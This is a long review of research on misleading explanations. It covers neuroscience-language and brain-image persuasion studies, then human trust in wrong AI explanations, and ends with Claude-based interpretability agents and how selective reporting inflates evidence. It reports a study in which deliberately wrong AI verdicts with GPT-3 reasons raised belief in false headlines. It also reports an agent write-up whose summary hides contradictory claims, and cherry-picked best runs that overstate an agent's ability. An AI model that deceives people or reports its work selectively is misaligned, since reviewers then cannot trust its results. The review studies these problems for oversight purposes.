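The neuroscience versions in the 2008 study were always longer than the plain ones, so people may have preferred them for their length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this with four of the original findings. They wrote long and short versions of each explanation, with and without neuroscience, and had students and paid online workers rate them.

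Length did matter, with long explanations averaging 0.34 and short ones 0.12. But explanations with neuroscience also averaged 0.34, compared with 0.11 for those without, and the two effects were independent. Quality mattered about three times as much as either, since good explanations averaged 0.58 and bad ones −0.13. The effect of neuroscience was clear for two of the four findings. For one of the others, the versions with neuroscience scored slightly lower, although that difference could easily be chance.

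In a second experiment, 255 people saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or said that the two were equal. They chose the good one on 63.5% of trials when neither mentioned the brain and on 51.7% when only the bad one did. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to the bad explanation therefore lowered that rate by about 12 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the students, while the online workers chose the good explanation about as often in both conditions.

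Talk of the brain seems to count in favour of whichever explanation contains it, which makes no difference when both do. If it simply clouded people's judgment, they should have done worst when both explanations contained neuroscience, but they did best then, at 72.0%. The reasons people gave fit this reading, since when they mentioned the brain, they counted it as a strength 84% of the time. One wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others were not persuaded, including a student who objected that saying where the processing happens is not a sufficient explanation.

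A third experiment compared technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe" with plain ones such as "brain scans". (Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures brain activity indirectly by tracking changes in blood oxygen.) Explanations got similar ratings with either wording, so the appeal doesn't depend on jargon.

Other groups have found the effect too. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran five online experiments with a total of 797 people, using only bad explanations. The neuroscience versions scored higher in all five, and the difference was statistically significant in four. Combining these results with the original one gives a difference of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.23 to 0.57.

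Whether neuroscience is special is less clear. In one replication that Weisberg and her co-authors describe, irrelevant social psychology did not raise ratings as irrelevant neuroscience did. But Michael and colleagues cite a study in which meaningless mathematics improved people's opinion of research abstracts. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor took up the question in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, and their later study found that people in several disciplines prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science. Neuroscience would then appeal to people because it is more basic than psychology.

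### Does expertise protect people?

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies. The first grew out of a lecture on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one of the four versions of the "curse of knowledge" explanation on a scale from −2 to 2.

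The students rated the good explanation highest when it came without neuroscience. The paper gives two sets of class averages, which agree on the order. The good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it in one set, and 1.56 and 1.00 in the other. The bad explanations scored close to or below zero, and the neuroscience made little difference to them, so for this one item it seems to have done only harm. Results varied a lot from year to year, and the pattern settled only after about 400 students had taken part, so a single demonstration with 50 students could have produced almost any result.

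In the second study, 430 people rated explanations online. The explanations covered all 18 original findings, and the raters ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Neuroscience language raised the ratings of people with less expertise. The boost shrank as expertise grew and, according to the fitted model, disappeared somewhere between a degree in natural science and a PhD in neuroscience. Unlike the 2008 study, this one found no evidence that the boost was limited to bad explanations.

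Participants at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, but only slightly, averaging 0.89 and 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3. Experts were no better than others at telling good explanations from bad, and some gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that only repeated the result. Ratings also varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations. The study fell short of the 1,000 participants Väth and colleagues had planned for, so it may have missed some smaller differences. Expertise seems to protect people from one irrelevant cue without making them good judges of explanations in general.

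Another experiment gives reason to doubt that knowledge is enough to protect people from being misled. Ali, Lifshitz and Raz (2014), in *Empirical neuroenchantment*, built a fake brain scanner out of discarded medical parts and an old salon hair dryer. They told 58 students that it could read minds, and asked each of them to think of two numbers, a colour and a country. The experimenter then used a magician's trick to learn the answers, which a computer displayed as if the scanner had found them. About 76% of the students believed the machine could read minds, including roughly 65% of the 26 who had taken a course in which one of the researchers repeatedly explained that mind-reading by brain scan is impossible.

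The demonstration can't show that the brain scanner itself persuaded the students, because it included no comparison with another machine. The students were also in a university laboratory with researchers who vouched for the device, and they saw it get the right answers. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that it may be reasonable to believe in a system outside one's expertise when it appears to work.

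### Brain images

In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) tested pictures instead of words. In their first experiment, 156 students read three invented news articles of about 300 words. One article claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because both television and arithmetic activate the temporal lobe, but shared activation does not imply improvement. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar chart of the same result and one with only text. They rated whether the scientific reasoning made sense on a scale from 1 to 4.

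Articles with a brain image got the highest ratings for reasoning, while those with a bar chart were rated no higher than text alone. To test whether brain images persuade only because they are complicated and colourful, a second experiment with 128 students compared them with coloured maps of activity across the scalp. Articles with brain images were again rated higher, but by a small margin. The difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an advantage of brain images and ignores a possible disadvantage.

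The third experiment used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", and 108 students. Students who saw a brain image agreed about 0.26 points more strongly that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. The image had no effect on whether they thought the title was a good summary. McCabe and Castel described the effects as small to medium and "not large".

Critics later disputed McCabe and Castel's claim that the pictures were equivalent. The television article argues that watching television and doing arithmetic use the brain in a similar way. The bar chart shows only that total activity in the temporal lobe was similar, while the brain images show patches of similar shape in similar places. The images are therefore better evidence of similarity, though not evidence that television improves arithmetic. A reader who rated the article with brain images higher may have been responding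 sensibly to the extra information. The comparison with the scalp map has the same problem, because the map draws on a few widely spaced electrodes and shows less detail than a scan.

### Ten more experiments

Michael and colleagues wanted to build on the brain-image result, but they had trouble reproducing it and found no published replications. They therefore ran ten replications of the original study's third experiment, which had produced the largest effect. The 1,971 participants included students, high school pupils, members of the public and online workers. Half of the replications used the article alone, and the other half added experts' criticism of its claims.

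Across the ten experiments, the effect of adding a brain image ranged from a 0.32-point increase in agreement with the article to a 0.06-point decrease. In four of them, people agreed slightly less when the image was included. Only one experiment, with 68 members of the public, reached statistical significance, and only just. The researchers combined all ten with the original data and estimated that a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.00 to 0.14.

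The original experiment's small size may explain much of the gap between 0.26 and 0.07. With 108 students and ratings that varied this much, a difference had to be at least about 0.25 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.07, any significant advantage for brain images in an experiment of that size would overstate it more than threefold. Journals tend to publish significant results, so the first published estimate of a small effect is often much too high.

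Michael and colleagues considered whether people had grown wary of neuroscience since 2008. Their five experiments on text count against this, since irrelevant neuroscience language still made explanations more convincing to the same kinds of online participants. Another possible explanation is that the picture adds little because the BBC article already talks about the brain throughout. Consistent with this, one experiment described in the 2015 paper compared explanations with no neuroscience, with neuroscience text, and with both neuroscience text and a brain image. The text raised the ratings, but the image had no further effect.

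Despite these results, brain images may sometimes persuade people. A 2013 commentary from the radio station KNKX points to work by Schweitzer and colleagues that found effects under some conditions, perhaps when the images stand out and people have little else to go on. It suggests asking when and why images might persuade people, rather than whether they do.

### Felt understanding and verdicts

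A 2023 meta-analysis that Väth and colleagues cite pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with about 13,800 participants, to test whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more convincing. It found a mild effect that was very unlikely to be due to chance but varied widely between experiments. Neuroscience text had a stronger effect than brain images. The effect was also stronger when the same people saw material both with and without neuroscience.

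The effect of neuroscience also depended on what researchers asked. It had more effect on how satisfied people felt, or how well they thought they understood, than on jury verdicts or how convincing they found the material. So it is more accurate to say that irrelevant neuroscience makes weak explanations satisfying than that it makes them convincing. The difference in questions may also explain part of the gap between text and images, because participants in the best-known text study judged how satisfying an explanation was, while those in the brain-image experiment that Michael and colleagues repeated said whether they agreed with a conclusion.

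Michael and colleagues cite several studies in which brain images had little or no influence of their own on mock jurors' verdicts. In at least one mock trial, however, written evidence from brain scans led to more guilty verdicts.

### Pictures that prove nothing

Ordinary photographs can also make a claim seem truer, even if they contain no evidence for it. In four experiments, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, asked people to decide quickly whether a claim was true. ("Truthiness" is the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for a feeling of truth.) In some of the experiments, the claim was that a celebrity was alive, or that the celebrity was dead. People also more often judged it true that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches when the claim appeared beside a photograph of macadamia nuts, which doesn't show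 what the nuts are related to.

The usual explanation is that a related photograph makes it easier to bring things to mind, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. A photograph of a bowl of nuts helps because most people know what nuts look like. Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain image may not help in the same way, because someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are can't connect the image to anything.

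The same research group reported several replications in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015). But the effect is small. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) cites an average of 0.23 standard deviations across studies and lists limits on when the effect occurs. The picture has to be related to the claim, and in one study it helped positive claims but not negative ones. People also have to see some claims with pictures and others without, so a page that illustrates every claim might gain nothing from its pictures.

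In experiments with statements and mock social media posts, Nadarevic and colleagues found no effect of pictures on belief. Repeating a statement and attributing it to a credible source both had strong effects. Illustrations therefore probably influence belief less than repetition or a trusted source does.

### Why the claim about images spread

McCabe and Castel's result circulated widely before anyone had repeated it. Colorado State University (2007) announced in a press release that brain images make cognitive research more believable. In the release, McCabe hoped the findings would make people think more before making sensational claims from brain scans, such as the claim that the brain has a "God spot". By late 2012, other scholars were citing the study nearly 40 times a year.

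Many papers that cited McCabe and Castel described their result in stronger terms than they had. Michael and colleagues quote an author in a medical journal who wrote that brain images "can be extremely misleading", and a paper on social issues that concluded that "clearly people are too easily convinced". An article in an education journal extended the result to teachers and scientists, although all of McCabe and Castel's participants were undergraduates. Some writers also cited the 2008 study of neuroscience language as evidence about brain images, though it used no images.

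The claim that brain images make weak explanations convincing was easy to believe, because the images are attractive and come from expensive machines. Readers may therefore have examined the evidence less closely. Some psychologists also worried that brain imaging was drawing money away from research on behaviour, and a study showing that the images fool people would have suited that view. The popular claim became an example of what it warned against, a striking and memorable finding that people accepted on weak evidence. Discover's blog post *Critiquing a Classic*, which praises the text study, had already warned of this risk there, calling it "the allure of that which confirms what we already thought we knew".

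Experiments have since shown that people judge neuroscience this way. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had 150 people read about an invented brain-scan study of violent offenders. In one version, the scans supposedly showed that the death penalty deters crime, and in the other that it doesn't. Supporters of the death penalty thought the research was better when it found a deterrent effect, and opponents thought it was better when it found none. The same thing happened when 149 other people read about an invented study of whether fetuses feel pain. Neither experiment had a version without neuroscience, so they can't show whether brain scans made people more or less biased than other evidence would have.

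The brain-image study is now used as a teaching example. Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, a page from an introductory psychology course, has students predict the results by moving bars on a chart before they see the real ones. Irrelevant sentences about the brain have continued to raise people's ratings in most of the replications, but a student could easily come away from such a lesson thinking that talk of the brain doesn't sway people.

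## Do people trust explanations of AI systems that are wrong?

The neuroscience experiments had people rate explanations of human behaviour. In other experiments, people judged an AI system after seeing an explanation of its output, and sometimes the system or the explanation was wrong. Accounts of this research often merge three outcomes: whether people feel they understand the system, whether they trust it, and whether they can predict what it will do or spot its mistakes. Someone who sees a spam filter highlight the word "prize" may feel she understands the filter and let it delete her mail unread, yet be unable to predict which message it will delete next.

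### Data scientists and altered data

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 people who build machine-learning models at a large technology company. They were given American census data from 1994, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tool that charted how the model used inputs such as age and education. Six people had a model that adds up a separate score for each input, so each input can have its own chart. The other five had SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

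The researchers had altered the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the dataset, as if someone had carelessly filled in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38, and the chart for age showed the jump. Four of the 11 participants noticed that something was odd. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had in mind, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense.

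Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the inputs with the least influence on the model appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable. But they were just as confident that they understood the charts and that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Across the whole survey, roughly two thirds of people rated the model as highly ready for use.

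People also read the rearranged charts as accurately as the real ones. The test covered only what a chart showed, such as which input came third, so someone could get full marks on a false chart. Only 5.6% of people could accurately say what the scores on the chart for a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand them at all.

### Accepting wrong advice

Explanations can also affect whether people follow a system's advice. Earlier studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations, but only when the system alone was more accurate than both the people alone and the people working with it. In that situation, anything that makes people defer to the system, even an empty explanation, will improve their results.

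Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by using an AI system about as accurate as the participants. People classified texts or answered questions from three datasets with the system's help. In some conditions, its recommendations came with explanations, such as highlighted words. People working with the system did better than people alone or the system alone, but the explanations did not improve results further. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

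Suppose an AI system's explanations lead a person to change her answers to four yes-or-no questions, each time to match the system's. If the system is right on two of those questions and wrong on the other two, her score stays the same. A researcher who measured only how often she agreed with the system would conclude that the explanations had worked.

HIVE, a large user study by Kim, Meister and colleagues, examined visual explanations. According to *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024), it found that such explanations do not let people tell a system's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

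### A system that could not see colour

Sieker and colleagues tested whether explanations would help people find a specific fault. They used systems that answer questions about pictures, such as "What season is it?", and gave them some of the pictures in black and white. They chose pictures that the systems got right in colour and wrong in black and white. The participants always saw the pictures in colour and did not know about the change. Eighty people saw only the systems' answers, and another 80 also saw the systems' one-sentence explanations. Both groups rated from 1 to 5 whether the system could recognize colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

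The researchers expected the explanations to expose the fault, but the systems often guessed plausible colours. Given a black-and-white version of a summer photograph, one system said the season was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". For the black-and-white pictures, the average rating of the systems' ability to recognize colours was about 1.7 without explanations and 2.2 with them. The ratings for every other ability were also higher with explanations.

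The paper's title is fair for colour, since the explanations led people to give the systems more credit for an ability they lacked. It is less clearly fair for the other abilities. The systems had lost only colour, so a higher rating for recognizing shapes may have been correct. The explanations also raised the ratings only a little. All the averages stayed below 3, the middle of the scale, presumably because people could see that the answers were wrong.

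### Reasons for a false claim

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and participants could change their answer. Some saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. About half of the labels were wrong.

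A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and giving a reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and giving a reason lowered it by another 0.72. People who said they knew a lot about the subject were not protected, and they believed false headlines slightly more than others did when the system gave reasons. Reasons that did not logically support the verdict were less persuasive for false headlines, so people were paying some attention to the content.

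GPT-3's reasons were arguments for a claim, not descriptions of how it reached its verdict. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reasons make a wrong system more persuasive, but weaker evidence about how people judge explanations of how a model works. One of the paper's trivia examples also looks mislabelled. The paper counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines do not depend on the trivia.

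### When a language model explains the chart

If people misread charts, an obvious remedy is to explain them in text. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 people recruited online. They saw charts and heat maps for seven AI systems, which had tasks such as predicting heart attacks or finding defects in circuit boards. Each person saw all seven both with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, that explained how to read the picture and what it showed.

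With the text, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Reported understanding rose in all seven cases. An earlier run with 63 people and an older language model gave similar results.

The experiment did not measure accuracy, since participants never had to predict what a system would do, find an error or answer a question about a chart. It also didn't include a misleading text to test whether people would trust it less. Truss and colleagues say that the text may have helped people understand the pictures or may only have given them an "illusion" of understanding, and their data cannot show which. For high-stakes uses, they recommend adding comprehension checks and tasks in which people look for errors.

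The text also gave people a reason for trust that was missing from the pictures. The researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any accuracy improvements from the studies the examples came from, and the text about circuit boards ended with the fact that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That may be a good reason to use the heat map, but it doesn't explain how the model works. People's sense that they understood rose most for the circuit boards, by 0.53 points, although this may be because they found that heat map hard to read without help.

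People whose sense of understanding grew more also tended to gain more trust. In the researchers' statistical model, this sense of understanding accounts for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. The researchers did not vary it separately, so the result doesn't prove that it caused the rise. If it did, a fluent but mistaken text might well increase both people's sense of understanding and their trust.

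### Less trust without better judgement

Explanations can also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI system's recommendation 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted information relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

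Evidence is mixed on whether explanations improve decisions. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, which summarizes a meta-analysis of more than 300 results, reports that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI systems performed together. Truss and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that found a benefit, and experiments in which heat maps helped specialists find manufacturing defects and interpret medical images. Some of the disagreement may arise because explanations that merely encourage people to defer to a system will improve decisions whenever the system is more accurate than they are, a problem that Bansal and colleagues avoided.

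### Do interpretability researchers make the same mistakes?

None of these experiments tested interpretability researchers on claims from their own field, so any conclusion about them is inferred from other groups. Kaur and colleagues' participants are the closest, since they knew machine learning and used tools like those they might use at work. Interpretability researchers probably have some advantages even over these participants.

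In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable, but these links were weak, with correlations of −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounted for only about 3% and 7% of the variation. One person with four years of experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts, while another with two months of experience worried about the jump in the chart for age.

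The other evidence on expertise is similar. In the neuroscience studies, expertise reduced the appeal of irrelevant brain talk but did not make people better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Experts also did little better than lay people at predicting how units would respond from feature visualizations. In Truss and colleagues' experiment, people who rarely used explanation tools gained most from the added text, but 59% of these online recruits claimed to use such tools at least weekly. That is hard to believe, so their answers are a poor measure of expertise. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025), which used a geography-guessing game, found that the effect of experience depends on the kind of explanation.

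The data scientists were only moderately familiar with the tools, whereas researchers who developed a method know what the numbers on their own charts mean. This should prevent simple misreadings, but the researchers can read a chart correctly and still not know whether it describes the network accurately.

Interpretability researchers also see many more examples than study participants do. Sieker and colleagues mixed several systems, with and without colour, so that people would not get used to one pattern. A researcher who read hundreds of answers from a single system would have a better chance of noticing that it went wrong on colours, but only because the wrong answers were visible. A wrong label on a neuron usually looks no different from a right one. Someone who has read 500 coherent lists of top-activating examples may become more confident in the lists, even though random directions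 in BERT produced coherent lists too.

Researchers' biggest advantage is that they can run checks, but a check helps only if it can reveal an error. Kaur and colleagues' first 11 participants could also run checks, because they had the data and the model. One of them compared averages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP about age, concluded "All's good!" and rated their confidence 7 out of 7. But the comparison used the altered data, so it could not show that the ages were wrong.

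Interpretability researchers have often run much better checks than participants in a short online experiment do. Machine-learning researchers discovered that some saliency maps stay the same when the network's weights are random, and that many of GPT-4's best-scoring labels fail on new sentences. This is a good reason not to assume that the field is as easily misled as those participants. But the checks can come late, as the user tests of feature visualizations did.

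Researchers also have a stake in their findings, which most participants in these experiments did not. People rated made-up brain-scan research more highly when its conclusion suited their views on the death penalty. A researcher who has spent months on a circuit may be similarly biased toward their own explanation of it, though nobody in these studies was judging their own work.

The results probably apply better to people who review or read interpretability research than to those who do it. A reviewer sees a few examples that someone else chose, often has little time to rerun the analysis, and may rely on the reputation of a method or laboratory. Several of Kaur and colleagues' participants trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular, and one reasoned that such a tool "must be doing something right".

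Researchers could test this on networks whose workings they already know, such as transformers built from known programs. They could give expert reviewers a mix of correct explanations and altered ones, much as Kaur and colleagues rearranged the labels on their charts, and include pictures with only some of them. The reviewers would rate their understanding and trust, then predict what the network does with new inputs. Letting half of them run their own checks first would show how much checking helps experts avoid trusting wrong explanations, beyond what their knowledge does alone.

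## What changes when an AI agent produces the demonstration?

An AI system can now choose the examples that reviewers of interpretability research see. An interpretability agent is a language model with research tools that plans experiments on a network, runs them and writes up the results. It can try far more inputs than a person can, which makes it easier to check an explanation but also easier to find a convincing example by luck.

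### How an interpretability agent works

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and test labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, but people set the procedure. FIND, published the same year, is a benchmark that tests how well interpretability methods describe what a function does. MAIA (2024) went further, with an agent that works with both images and text, designs its own experiments, and uses the results to refine its hypotheses.

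*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes a more recent agent, which Tal Haklay and colleagues built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent explains the parts of a circuit that researchers have already found. It studies one attention head or MLP layer at a time, starting from 20 example prompts and some initial measurements. Its four tools list the tokens in a prompt, show which tokens a head attends to, translate a component's output into the next words it makes more likely (the logit lens), and run activation patching.

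In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and requests experiments to decide between them, often on sentences it wrote itself. When it considers a hypothesis settled, it stops and writes a short description with a summary of the key evidence. Claude then sorts the components into groups with a shared function, using only these write-ups. The agent's choices at each step affect what a reviewer will see.

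| Step | What the agent chooses | What a reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Which explanations to consider | Better explanations it never proposed |
| Inputs | Which new sentences to test | Sentences on which the explanation fails |
| Tools | Which measurements to take | Measurements that would have disagreed |
| Stopping | When the evidence is sufficient | What the next experiment would have found |
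| Write-up | Which results count as key evidence | Weak results and abandoned ideas |

The researchers limited some of the agent's choices. They picked the circuits and starting prompts, required patching, and told the agent to address significant exceptions, but the agent still decided which exceptions were significant.

In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had called a name mover because it copies the remaining name to the output. The agent noticed that the head attended to the person who was not giving anything, for example to Ryan when Kenneth was the giver. It then wrote sentences about talking, listening and looking to test whether the head responded only to giving. In its final report, the agent stated that the head identifies human recipients and does not respond to companies or celestial bodies.

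The report is fluent and mostly plausible, but it says the specialization "makes evolutionary sense", which none of the agent's tools could test. It also concludes that the head must carry structural information and not a name's identity, because patching did not transfer specific names. Yet it says the head's output gives the attended name a probability near 1. These two claims are hard to reconcile, and only the second fits Wang and colleagues' account. A reviewer who read only the closing summary would not notice the conflict, because the summary mentions neither claim and credits the head with "high accuracy across diverse prompts".

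### Six published circuits

The researchers tested the agent by comparing its explanations with those in six published circuit studies. Two of the circuits perform the Mary-and-John task, one in GPT-2 small and one in a small Pythia model. The others complete years, form acronyms, recall an object's colour, and recall which object is in which box. Each circuit has between 8 and 64 components. The agent analysed every component three times, making 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per analysis.

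GPT-5 judged each of the agent's explanations by picking the published description that matched it best. The researchers also checked whether the agent had grouped the components as in the original studies.

In the baseline, Claude explained a fixed set of measurements in a single pass and could not request more experiments. The agent and the baseline both came fairly close to the published explanations, though neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the baseline, so its freedom to request more experiments brought no consistent gain.

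The agent may have learned little from the extra experiments, but the scoring is also coarse. The judge chose among only two to seven descriptions per circuit, so an explanation could be wrong in its details and still match the right description. The circuit for years has two groups, one all attention heads and the other all MLP layers, so anyone who knew a component's type could have sorted it correctly without an experiment. The researchers add that comparing final answers gives the agent no credit for testing its hypotheses on new sentences, which the baseline could not do.

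### Memory or experiment?

The answers might also have been in the agent's training data. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without tools, it listed the attention heads by number and gave their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit, although it got some heads wrong and mistakenly credited the work to Anthropic.

The experiments gave little sign of this. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, though one from the one-pass system used "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published findings perfectly, even though the underlying model had effectively seen them in training. For the task with objects in boxes, Claude said it did not know the study, but it could often guess a high-level procedure much like the published one. Few behaviours have a well-documented circuit,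 so a plausible guess has a good chance of being close.

To test whether the systems were relying on memory or on evidence, the researchers added noise to the tool results for the Mary-and-John task. They blended each result with a shuffled copy of itself in varying proportions. When the noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, both systems did much worse, so they must have been relying largely on the measurements.

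At lower noise levels, performance hardly changed. Memory could explain this, but the signal could also still have been visible. Suppose a measurement gives the right name a probability of 0.9 and every other word almost nothing. With 70% noise, a random word gets 0.63 and the right name keeps 0.27. Over ten prompts, the random word would have no relation to the sentence, while the name that occurs only once in the sentence would keep ranking second, so a careful reader could still work out what the head does.

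### When the published explanation is the weak one

The agent was right to disagree with the literature in some cases. An earlier study had labelled one head in the Pythia circuit a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the researchers ran the head on 150 passages from The Pile. The head clearly leaned towards the previous token, but attended to it most in only 42% of the passages, so the label was wrong for most of them.

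The circuit for objects in boxes had a similar problem. Its largest group contains 40 heads that supposedly fetch the right object. Using 500 examples, the researchers checked whether each head attended most to that object, whether its output favoured a wrong one, and whether replacing its activation made the right answer more likely. Several heads did not fit this description.

An agent that reported these heads accurately would have lost points for disagreeing with the published labels. Agreement with earlier work is therefore a poor measure of an agent's reliability, even when the agent has not memorized that work.

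### Swapping heads

The researchers propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that control where a head attends and, separately, those that control what it writes. They measured how far each swap shifted the model's predictions on 40 examples, and used the average as the distance between the two heads.

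The researchers judge the groups with a silhouette score, which is higher when heads are close to others in their own group and far from other groups. If a head's average distance is 0.2 to its own group and 0.5 to the nearest other group, its score is (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Scores near 0 mean the groups overlap, and negative scores mean heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own. The table gives the average scores for the five circuits they tested this way.

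| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average run | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups scored higher than random groups on all five circuits, so it had found some real structure. Its average run scored below the published groups on every circuit, but its best run scored above them on three. Someone who saw only the best runs could conclude that the agent outperforms human experts at most of these tasks.

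Haklay and colleagues report both figures and suggest that the score could help people pick the most coherent of several runs. That is reasonable, but choosing a run by its score would make that score too high, as with any circular analysis, so the winning run would need a fresh check.

The swap test scores only the grouping. Exchanging the names of two groups, so that the name movers became "previous-token heads" and vice versa, wouldn't change the score. The researchers call the test a proof of concept and don't claim it solves the other problems they found.

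### Finding a pattern in nothing

Even an honest agent can produce misleading evidence if it tries many things and shows only the ones that worked. In the BERT study, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the sentence sets picked at random. At that rate, an agent that inspects 20 independent random sets has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.86²⁰) of finding at least one that seems to show a pattern, and it will find 2.8 on average.

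If the agent sees patterns in random sets as often as a single annotator did, about a third of the time, it will find them in six or seven of 20 sets. Nobody has measured this rate for the agents described here. The agent's sets may not be independent, because an agent that follows up a hypothesis tends to choose similar sentences, and 20 similar sets give fewer opportunities for a chance pattern than 20 unrelated ones. But an agent that rewords its hypothesis after each set has more opportunities to find one.

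Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, measure how much a convincing result should change anyone's mind by dividing the probability of seeing such a result if the claim is true by the probability of seeing one if it is false. The further this ratio is above 1, the stronger the evidence for the claim.

Suppose a meaningful unit shows a pattern in 80% of sets of examples and a meaningless unit does so in 14%. If the agent chose one set in advance and it shows a pattern, that result is about 5.7 times as likely for a meaningful unit as for a meaningless one (0.80 ÷ 0.14). A reviewer who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be 85% sure that the unit is meaningful. But if the agent looked at 20 sets and showed the best one, a meaningful unit would almost certainly yield a pattern and a meaningless one would do so 95% of the time. The ratio is then about 1.05,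 and the reviewer should be only 51% sure. The reviewer sees the same exhibit in both cases, so they need to know how many sets the agent tried.

An agent can run thousands of trials, enough to produce many apparent patterns by chance. If it inspected 1,000 independent meaningless sets, it would find about 140 with an apparent pattern, and could fill a long appendix with them without fabricating anything. If it then tested each one on new data, and chance patterns passed that test 5% of the time, about seven would pass. Haklay and colleagues' agent made more than 6,000 tool calls. Many of these only looked up token positions or repeated earlier measurements, so they are not 6,000 separate tests. But if one call in 1,000 gave a misleading result by chance, the agent would still have about six such results to build on.

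People also search for patterns in this way, and did so long before agents existed. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that polished, persuasive results used to be hard to make, so readers could treat polish as a rough sign of quality, and that generative AI has removed that difficulty. They also point out that nothing done after the data are recorded, such as improving the figures or the prose, can add information about whether the claim is true.

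Their worked example is research that reconstructs what a person saw from a brain scan. An image generator can turn a weak signal, such as "some kind of animal", into a realistic photograph. A genuine reconstruction might look realistic, say, 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, a ratio of only 1.06. A more informative test is whether people can use the reconstruction to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates. They might succeed 90% of the time with a genuine reconstruction and 1% of the time with a spurious one, a ratio of 90. Feature visualizations raise the same difficulty, because the constraints that make them look natural also make a natural look weak evidence that they are accurate.

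*Phantom Evidence* is a theoretical paper with no experiment on reviewers, and its headline numbers are chosen for illustration. It acknowledges that its worked example comes from its authors' own earlier research, and that it is often impossible to determine how many analyses someone effectively tried. The paper therefore explains how selection weakens evidence, but doesn't measure how often agents select in this way or how often reviewers are misled.

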